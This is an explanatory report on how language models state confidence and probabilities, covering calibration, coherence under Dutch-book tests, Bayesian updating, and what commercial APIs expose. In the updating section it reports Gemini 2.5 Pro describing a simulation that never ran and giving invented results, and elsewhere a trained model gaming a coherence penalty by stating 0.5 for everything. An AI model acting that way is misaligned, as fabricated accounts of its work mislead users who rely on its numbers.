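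**Imitation.** A language model learns from text by people, who often sound surer than they should. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. This is plausible, but they have no experiment to support it, and all three work for a company that develops an alternative to language models. Lin, Hilton and Evans also found that after further training, GPT-3 could state useful confidences on problems where human habits of speech were no guide, which limits how widely the argument applies.

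**Clustering on a few values.** Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

The few values the models use are a problem because nearly all of them are high, not because they are round. Stating p when the real chance is q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score, so rounding to the nearest 5% adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, while stating 95% for an answer with a 55% chance of being right adds 0.16. The prompt may also suggest particular values. The ConfidenceBench prompt gives 25 as the figure for a guess, and Flash-Lite's low confidences clustered around 25.

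When post-training rewards only correct final answers, a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence is penalized no more than one stated with 20%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a study by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on worked examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while training on rewards made them overconfident. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites two more studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning (training on rewards). This evidence is stronger than the evidence for imitation because it compares kinds of training.

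One would expect a reward for good calibration to solve the problem. A common version gives each reply the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 0.9 scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.3 scores only −0.09. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence didn't become any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It had mostly moved from one favourite set of values to another. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

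Their explanation is that this kind of training learns only from what the model already writes. Suppose a model solves a question 30% of the time, so that the best confidence is 0.30, but writes 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.30 in the other 2%. The push towards 0.30 is proportional to

share of 0.30 × share of 0.95 × (0.95 − 0.30)²

which is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.4225, or about 0.008. If the model wrote each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, some 13 times as strong. A model that almost never writes a low number therefore learns very slowly to write one.

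Another explanation, which Meyer and colleagues mention from a 2025 study by Seo and colleagues, is that a model's stated confidence depends too little on the answer it has just given. For example, a model might write 90% because the question looks like one it can usually answer. This would explain why confidence sometimes tracks the subject or difficulty of a question but not individual mistakes.

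### Words such as "unlikely"

Most people judge a model's confidence from words such as "likely" or "possible" in its answers and never ask it for a percentage. These words can mean different things to the model and the reader. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people.

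The models put the expressions in the same order as people do. They agreed closely with people, and with one another, on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most of the others. The biggest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading here because some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others about fifty.

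Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. If a model uses "unlikely" with the same meaning it assigns when reading the word, someone it tells that a side effect is unlikely will tend to think the side effect is rarer than the model's number implies. Petridis and colleagues stress this bias for negative words in their abstract, but the bias for positive words was only about 2 points smaller, and they describe that difference as suggestive rather than established.

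In another test, a model described a number in words and then, in a separate call, turned the words back into a number. The frontier models usually got close to the original number, but a few of the others did no better than chance.

These tests measure how models interpret the words. Finding out how often the things that models call "unlikely" actually happen would require the same kind of test as for stated percentages. Readers are another source of error. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers and trusted longer explanations more even when they were no more accurate.

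### What overconfidence does to a routing rule

Suppose a company uses a model to answer 1,000 customer questions. The company sends answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% straight to the customer, and an employee checks the rest. The model gives a confidence of 95% for 900 of the answers.

If the 95% is accurate, those 900 answers contain 45 errors. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it states 95%, they contain 180. The company would then send out four times as many wrong answers as it planned for, and it couldn't tell this from the replies.

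Raising the threshold doesn't help much. If all 900 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, a threshold of 96% sends them all to the employee, and any threshold up to 95% lets them all through. The rule can catch more errors only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidences than right ones, so AUROC matters as much as calibration for this purpose.

But the company could find the problem with little work by checking 100 of the 900 answers, chosen at random. It should find about 5 errors if the 95% is accurate and about 20 if the real figure is 80%. If the company treated 10 or more errors as a warning, it would get a false alarm about 3% of the time and miss the problem about 1 time in 400.

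### Four ways to improve stated confidence

| Remedy | Changes the model's weights | Needs questions with known answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for several candidate answers | No | No | The right answer isn't among them |
| Combine with repeated runs | No | No | The model repeats the same error |
| Correct the figures afterwards | No | Yes | The model, prompt or type of question changes |
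| Train the model to state confidence | Yes | Yes | The model still uses only a few values, or the questions are unlike those in training |

Asking a model for several candidate answers may lower its stated confidence in the first one by bringing other plausible answers into consideration. For example, a model might answer "Sydney, 90%" when asked only for the capital of Australia, but give Canberra 55%, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 5% when asked for three candidates. Tian and colleagues found that asking for several guesses tended to improve calibration.

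The method fails when the list leaves out the right answer. In the factual test of Verbalised Sampling, at least one of the five answers was right on only 44.8% of the questions. If a model makes its five probabilities add up to 100% on every question, the total is therefore too high by an average of 55.2 percentage points. A prompt can also ask for the probability of "none of these", but a separate test is needed to find out whether the model uses that option sensibly.

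**Repeated runs.** Since a stated confidence and the agreement between runs are different signals, averaging them might give a better one. Meyer and colleagues tried this with three extra runs per question, using

combined score = (stated confidence + share of extra runs that agree) / 2

The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet. Neither change was statistically reliable. Agreement alone had a much lower AUROC than stated confidence, at 0.765 and 0.790, partly because three runs can give only four different scores.

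The average can also raise confidence in a wrong answer. If a model states 70% for a wrong answer and gives the same answer in all three extra runs, the combined score is 85%. This isn't rare, since all three extra runs repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. More runs would give a finer score but wouldn't fix this problem.

Forecasting bots also combine several runs, with more success. They combine the probabilities themselves, which evens out random variation in the stated numbers, and they often do new research for each run.

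**Correction on labelled data.** In the routing example, the company could use its checks to replace every stated 95% with 80%. To correct many different values at once, people often fit a curve such as

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b × ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the stated confidence, p′ the corrected one, and a and b are chosen to fit the known answers. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, 95% becomes about 81%, 80% becomes 67%, and 50% stays where it is.

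The correction brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model states 95% on all 900 answers and 80% of them are right, changing the figure to 80% lowers the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16. The company still can't tell which 180 answers are wrong. As long as b is positive, the curve doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't raise the AUROC.

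A correction curve fitted to one set of questions can work badly on another. Karmakar and Chatterjee's models were roughly calibrated on some easy benchmarks but off by more than 60 points on MMLU-Pro, so a curve fitted to the easy benchmarks would be almost useless on MMLU-Pro. The known answers must also be right. Before Meyer and colleagues corrected the scoring errors, DeepSeek's accuracy appeared to be 86% instead of 90.9%, and a curve fitted to those labels would have pushed its confidence about 5 points too low. Models also seldom state low confidences. If fewer than 5% are below 50%, then 200 labelled questions will include fewer than ten, and the curve will be mostly guesswork in that range.

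Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) nonetheless reports that most winning forecasting bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and limit extreme values. Limiting extreme values is worthwhile because of the scoring rule. A bot that states 99.9% when a rival states 97% gains about 3 points on that rival if the event happens and loses about 340 if it doesn't. Bot makers in the spring survey disagreed about whether recalibration helps.

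**Training.** This remedy can change which answers get a low confidence, which a correction curve can't do. Wang, Luo and colleagues add a stage before the reward-based training. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target halfway between the share of right answers to that question and its own result:

target = 0.5 × share right + 0.5 × z

If the model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, the target confidence is 0.8 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the model's accuracy on the question. The model then trains on the same number of examples for each target value, so it learns to write low numbers as well as high ones. It learns the confidence from every example but the reasoning only from the right answers, so it doesn't learn bad solutions.

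On 16 question sets, this improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five kinds of reward-based training they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same. But a user with text-only access to someone else's model can't do any of this. Training can also fail on unfamiliar questions. On obscure factual questions, for example, the larger of Finlay and colleagues' two models was still far too confident before reasoning.

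## Whether stated probabilities obey the rules of probability

Checking whether a model is overconfident requires knowing which of its answers were right, but some errors can be found from its stated probabilities alone. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro two related questions in separate chats. The model gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because Russia controls at least 70% whenever it controls at least 75%.

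### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. The main rule is that when two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and a special case can't be more likely than the general one. The probabilities of competing answers to one question can add up to less than 1, as those of the five coffee jokes did, but not to more.

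Philosophers and statisticians often explain coherence through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and a forecaster will buy or sell it at a price equal to the stated probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who gives both a claim and its denial a probability of 0.51. That person would pay $1.02 for the two tickets and get back $1, losing two cents whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees one side a profit is called a Dutch book.

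The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book (a combination of bets that wins in every case) against it. If all the probabilities come from one distribution, each bet's price equals its average payout under that distribution, so every combination of bets has an average profit of zero and can't win in every case. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no single distribution gives all the probabilities, some combination of bets wins in every case.

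Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to forecasts of stock returns. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's usual daily variation), 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can therefore buy a third of a ticket on each half and sell a third of a ticket on the whole range:

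| Bet | Now | Later, if the return is from −1 to 0 | Later, if it is from 0 to 1 | Later, if it is outside both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ⅓ of "−1 to 0" | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy ⅓ of "0 to 1" | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell ⅓ of "−1 to 1" | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments always cancel, and the bettor keeps 0.0111. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest profit of this kind as their measure of incoherence. For stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is the highest value that a bettor can guarantee for

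b₁(x₁ − p₁) + b₂(x₂ − p₂) + … + bₙ(xₙ − pₙ), with |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

where xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if not, and bᵢ is the stake, which is negative for a sale. The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them fit, and no smaller change would.

### Stock forecasts from fifteen models

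For the main study, Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gives 100 stock-days. The prompt lists the stock's last 60 daily returns and asks for the probability of one event on the next day. Four basic ranges, with borders at −1, 0 and 1, combine into 14 such events. The model answers each question in a separate session, to four decimal places. Across all versions of the prompt, the study collected 365,100 responses from 15 models.

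The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding to four decimals can account for a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points for them to be coherent.

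The models differed about a hundredfold in coherence, but their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The scores probably varied so little partly because nobody can predict the next day's return much better than by using past frequencies. The more coherent models also tended to be slightly more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy.

Incoherence rose when the questions had more logical connections. With GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the profit by 0.0024 on average. Part of that increase is automatic, because adding events can never lower the measure. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events each. Some sets contained all the joint events whose probabilities add up to that of a single event, and the others spread the joint events out so that every such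 sum was missing at least one. The profit was higher for the complete sets, by 0.0010 when the joint events covered two stocks and 0.0021 when they covered two days.

### Coffee, phone batteries and news headlines

Other versions of the prompt kept the 14 events the same and changed something else. All of these tests used GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
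| Add a procedure: count past returns in each range, then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five runs | Slightly lower |

Andrews and Sarkar also added notes from the person asking, with little or no bearing on the forecast. In one, the person mentioned having had coffee that morning, and in another, that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of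 "around 70%".

An irrelevant number can make a model's probabilities incoherent because the same note goes with every question. Suppose a model would give an event 0.30 and its opposite 0.70. If the 70% in the note pulls the first up to 0.40 and leaves the second at 0.70, the two add up to 1.10. The study doesn't establish this mechanism, but it would explain why a suggested figure harms coherence more than a mention of a cup of coffee does.

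The headline is different because news about a company is a good reason to change a forecast, but the new probabilities should still be consistent with each other. With a separate session for each question, the model interprets the headline 14 times, and its interpretation may vary.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. A coherent forecast can also be useless without being wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that must choose among three labels and always assigns a probability of ⅓ to each label and ⅔ to its negation. These probabilities pass every test of coherence but provide no information about the case at hand.

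Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either, because a calibration test usually asks each question in only one form. It might rain 70% of the time when a model gives rain a 70% chance, but the same model might give dry weather a 50% chance when asked about that instead. In an extreme case, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and asked it how likely each answer was to be right. The probabilities it stated for the different answers to one question should add up to at most 1, but on average they added up to about 6.

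Coherence can be checked before any outcomes are known, because the check uses only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the questions. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore measure it for returns two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the profit for next-day returns.

However, a good coherence score can be a side effect of overconfidence. If a model states nearly 100% for a two-step question and nearly 100% for each step, the numbers satisfy the product rule, since 1 × 1 = 1. Matta and colleagues found that the Qwen model's stated confidence passed several of their tests for this reason. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites studies in which larger models broke the rules of probability less often than smaller ones, and overconfidence may explain part of that difference. *Understanding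 as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found almost no incoherence in Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities on most tests, but nearly all of those probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

### Separate chats and a single chat

Filbry and colleagues compared the two settings directly. They took questions about future events from ForecastBench, wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules, and put them to three models. These answers all come from Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate chats:

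| Rule | First question | Second question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | Will China not do so? | 35% and 88% |
| A special case is no more likely than the general one | Will Nvidia's share price close below $150 in 2026? | Below $140? | 80% and 90% |
| Two wordings of one event get the same probability | Will a conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% |

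For almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When each model answered the related questions in one chat, with its earlier answers in view, Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one.

The rates for separate chats are somewhat inflated. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation, however small, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so a model could break the third rule just because its answers varied between runs. At least one pair also isn't quite equivalent, since a court can block a regulation temporarily without striking it down. But many of the gaps in the printed examples are 10 points or more, and the large improvement within one chat is hard to explain if the models don't know the rules.

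In separate calls, the model computes each probability from that call's prompt alone, and no step compares it with the model's answers in other calls. Randomness explains only part of the inconsistency. In the stock study, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so the model repeated much the same contradictions each time.

Dragonevskiy offers a further explanation, based on what a model learns in pretraining. Suppose half the writers in a text collection assert a claim and half deny it, and each side tends to write in its own style, so that the style identifies the side 60% of the time. A model that has learned this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when a prompt resembles the first side's writing and 0.4 when it resembles the second's. These probabilities are correct as predictions of the next words, but they are incoherent as answers to a user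 because they change with the phrasing of the question, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The proof concerns token probabilities in an idealised model, so whether it explains the contradictions in stated probabilities is an open question.

Separate calls don't always produce contradictions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are

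P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes, if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes, if careless)

0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374

Each model gave each of the five numbers in a separate call, and Potash compared the first with the total computed from the other four. Across 90 problems, the average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other models did worse, and Claude Haiku 5.5's error was equivalent to about 9 points at a probability near 50%.

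All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler problems that stated every number. The large differences came mostly from longer chains of claims, especially when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. A model's answers seem to be consistent across calls when it can calculate each one, and inconsistent when it has to make a judgement, as in most real forecasts.

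### Updating on new evidence

Coherence also applies to how probabilities change in response to evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the philosopher David Lewis with a betting argument for planning to update in this way.

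Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. In one problem, four proteins are equally likely at first, and the prompt gives the distribution of a measurement for each. The measurement is −1.47. The formula for the bell curve gives a density of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two, so Xylocorein's new probability should be 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Gemma-4-31B stated 0.643 with its reasoning mode off and 0.967 with it on.

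The same pattern held more widely. Without reasoning, all five models tested gave the right protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would after choosing its own experiments. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact answers when they used it.

A harder version has no exact formula, and the usual solution is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it described a simulation that never took place and reported invented results:

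| Protein | Correct probability | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

When Filbry and colleagues told the model not to simulate, it reasoned from averages and gave Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of zero. That is a serious error in a series of updates, because each update multiplies the previous probability, so no later evidence can raise it above zero. With a Python tool, the model wrote a correct simulation, and its answers were within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct values.

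These problems give the model all the probabilities it needs, so they mainly test calculation, which code does well. In most real cases the model must also supply the starting probabilities and judge the strength of the evidence. The closest test of this is a game of Twenty Questions about animals, in which Filbry and colleagues compared each model's updated probabilities with those implied by its own answers about single questions. Reasoning helped a lot there too, but only Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent, and only for about ten questions.

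More reasoning also doesn't necessarily make separate answers agree. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and was the most coherent, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. When rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers became neither more nor less coherent.

### Whether small contradictions matter

People's probabilities are incoherent too. Li and colleagues describe a well-known finding from psychology that when people judge three or more competing possibilities one at a time, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1. People manage well enough despite this, and nobody can place bets against a chatbot's answers, so one could reasonably conclude that small contradictions in a model's probabilities are harmless.

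For the best models this is largely right, and how much incoherence hurts accuracy can be calculated. Replacing an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set (the one with the smallest sum of squared changes) improves the total Brier score whatever happens. Gemini's 35% and 88% on Taiwan add up to 123%, so the nearest coherent pair is 23.5% and 76.5%. The average Brier score of the two forecasts improves by 0.013, from 0.598 to 0.585 if China blockades Taiwan and from 0.068 to 0.055 if it doesn't. For the three stock probabilities, the same correction improves the score by only about 0.0001, which is negligible next to Brier scores of about 0.2.

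Contradictions do more damage when a program acts on the numbers. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for the probability of 480 statements and of their negations, in separate calls. It put both above 50% in 47 cases and both below 50% in 10. In those cases, a program that acts on anything above 50% would behave differently depending on how its developer had phrased the question. Someone who wants a particular answer can also choose the phrasing that produces it. For example, the stated chance of a blockade is 35% if one asks for it directly, but 12% if one asks for the chance of no blockade and subtracts that from 100%.

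The comparison with people is also imperfect, because someone who says 35% and later 88% may notice the contradiction, or can be shown it, and will usually revise one of the numbers. Separate calls to a model don't share context, so the user has to look for the contradiction.

That is worth doing even if the contradiction is harmless, because it can reveal a bad estimate. In Potash's tests, answers with a large discrepancy were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as coherent ones, depending on the model. This is partly because two very different estimates of the same quantity can't both be close to it. The discrepancy alone doesn't show which estimate is worse. When the two disagreed strongly, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the total computed from the parts was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

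### Repairing an incoherent set

Asking all the related questions in one prompt is the simplest remedy and, for models that write text, apparently the most effective. It reduced the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities to about the size of a rounding error. A VS prompt that asks for all possible answers with their probabilities in one reply does something similar. However, Jev 1.13, which returns probabilities without writing text, was exactly as incoherent when Li and colleagues sent ten related questions in one request as when they sent them separately.

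Joint questions also don't make the probabilities more accurate. A model that has just written 35% for an event can write 65% for its opposite by subtraction, and if the 35% was wrong, the 65% is equally wrong. A user can get the same coherence by asking one question and doing the subtraction. For the stock forecasts, a user need only ask for the probabilities of the four basic ranges, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute the probabilities of the other ten events by addition. None of this is possible when the questions come from different users or when nobody has noticed that they are related.

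Averaging several runs reduces only the part of the incoherence that varies from run to run, which was small for GPT-OSS-120B. Potash separated the varying part from the constant part by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording and would shrink with averaging, while much of Gemini's stayed the same.

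The third remedy is to collect the probabilities and then have a program replace them with the nearest coherent set. This is quick for a few related questions, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no claim. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of claims.

The guarantee of a better Brier score also applies only to the set as a whole. If China doesn't blockade Taiwan, the correction improves the 35% forecast and makes the 88% forecast worse. The correction can also leave fewer forecasts on the right side of 50%, because making two answers agree can move the better one towards the worse one. When Dragonevskiy repaired a small model's token probabilities this way, the share on the right side rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to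 46.8% for pairs of equivalent questions.

Someone with access to the weights can also train a model to be coherent. Dragonevskiy penalised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for every profit a bettor could have made from its token probabilities. In about half the first runs, the model escaped the penalty without learning anything useful, either by giving every claim a probability of 0.5 or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a Brier score on claims with known answers largely prevented this.

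## Which deployment settings these methods suit

Few people who use a language model can retrain it. Most send requests to a model that a company runs, and the company decides whether they can see token probabilities, change the temperature or read the model's reasoning. In late 2026, users of several of the strongest models can't see token probabilities or change the temperature, and they can read the reasoning only in a limited form, so text-only methods are often the only option.

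### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google expose

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p value and returns no log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they should still return log-probabilities with reasoning off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and it is safer to send a test request than to assume that either has fewer restrictions.

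OpenAI made the same distinction in its previous generation of models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message for GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some logprobs.

Anthropic's models are at least as closed. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude family out of their study because it doesn't give users log-probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 rejects requests to turn off its reasoning mode, which is always on. It also rejects prefill, in which the developer writes the start of the reply. According to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p value. The previous version allows only a temperature of exactly 1.0 and a top-p of at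 least 0.99, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

Google's models are available through more than one interface, and access to log-probabilities may differ between them. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error and was told that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. A developer would have to test whether a particular model provides them through Google's own interface.

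Reasoning text has become harder to get. OpenAI offers developers a summary instead of the raw reasoning. According to a user's report, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, the interface for Claude Opus 4.7 hides the reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. A summary can leave out the step where the model guessed, so it is weak evidence about whether an answer is right.

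An open-weight model on the user's own computer has none of these limits:

| Model | Token probabilities | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Default only | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off | Optional |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | Default only | Always on |
| Open-weight model, run locally | Every token | Any value | Depends on the model; all text visible |

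If another company hosts the open-weight model, the user sees only what that company's interface returns.

Providers began to sell probabilities in another form while they restricted log-probabilities. A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for an answer instead of writing a reply. Jev started the trend, and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists later models from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, runs on GPT-6 Luna. Decision models are an alternative to verbalised confidence for yes-or-no questions and short lists of options, but they can't estimate how likely a paragraph of free text is to be right unless someone first turns that into a question with fixed answers.

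### Why providers withhold token probabilities

Token probabilities reveal facts about the model that produced them. A network computes the logits for perhaps 100,000 tokens from an internal list of only a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't vary freely, and the pattern in them depends on the list's length. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used this to find the length for two older OpenAI models (1,024 and 2,048), and recovered the final layer of each for under $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson et al., 2024) estimated a length of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Neither paper recovered a whole model. Carlini's team informed the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces.

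Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold token probabilities. A competitor can train a copy of a model on its replies, and a reply with token probabilities carries more information than the text alone because it includes likely alternatives to the words in the reply.

Neither reason explains why OpenAI would return log-probabilities with reasoning off but refuse them with reasoning on. Perhaps they are less useful with reasoning on, because the final token probabilities only show how likely the answer is after one particular piece of reasoning. They could also reveal something about reasoning that OpenAI hides. OpenAI's documentation states the restriction without explaining it.

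### What each method costs

An output token costs five times as much as an input token on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Fable 5.1, so methods that lengthen the reply cost much more than methods that lengthen the prompt.

Take a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 200. Suppose that a VS prompt adds 60 tokens to the input and that each of its five candidates needs 10 more for a tag and a probability. The reply then has 5 × 210 = 1,050 tokens, a little over five times as many as a single answer. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so one VS request costs

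(560 × $0.10 + 1,050 × $0.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.00058

compared with $0.00015 for a direct request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices 100 times as high, and Astra also reasons before it answers. Providers bill reasoning as output, so the last column of this table assumes 1,000 reasoning tokens per call.

| Method | 1,000 requests, GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | 1,000 requests, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
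| One answer | $0.15 | $65 |
| One answer with a stated confidence | $0.16 | $66 |
| VS with five candidates | $0.58 | $108 |
| Twenty repeated calls | $3.00 | $1,300 |
| One call with token probabilities | $0.15 | Not offered |

On Luna, a user who keeps one of the five candidates pays 3.9 times the price of a direct answer. A user who keeps all five pays about $0.12 per thousand responses, compared with $0.15 for separate calls, because the model reads the prompt only once. On Astra, a user who keeps all five pays a third as much per response as for a direct answer, provided the model reasons about as long for five candidates as for one.

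Twenty repeated calls cost twenty times as much as one on either model. Caching the prompt with the provider reduces only the input cost, which is a third of the price of a direct call on Luna. The calls can run at the same time, though, so the user waits only for the slowest. When one reply contains five candidates, the model writes them one after another, so the last arrives roughly five times as late as a single answer would, not counting reasoning time.

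When log-probabilities are unavailable, asking the model to state its confidence is the cheapest addition, but interpreting the answers requires a set of labelled questions, and labelling them may cost more than all the model calls.

### Applications built on a closed model

Replacing an older chat model with a reasoning model can remove a confidence score that an application depends on. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini had to remove the request for log-probabilities and asked for other ways to score confidence.

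The obvious substitute is a number the model writes. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, another developer asks whether such a number is good enough to compute AUROC for a yes-or-no classifier, or is "just a random number". Someone warns in reply that models tend to repeat certain numbers, so the developer should first check that the model writes enough different values to rank the cases.

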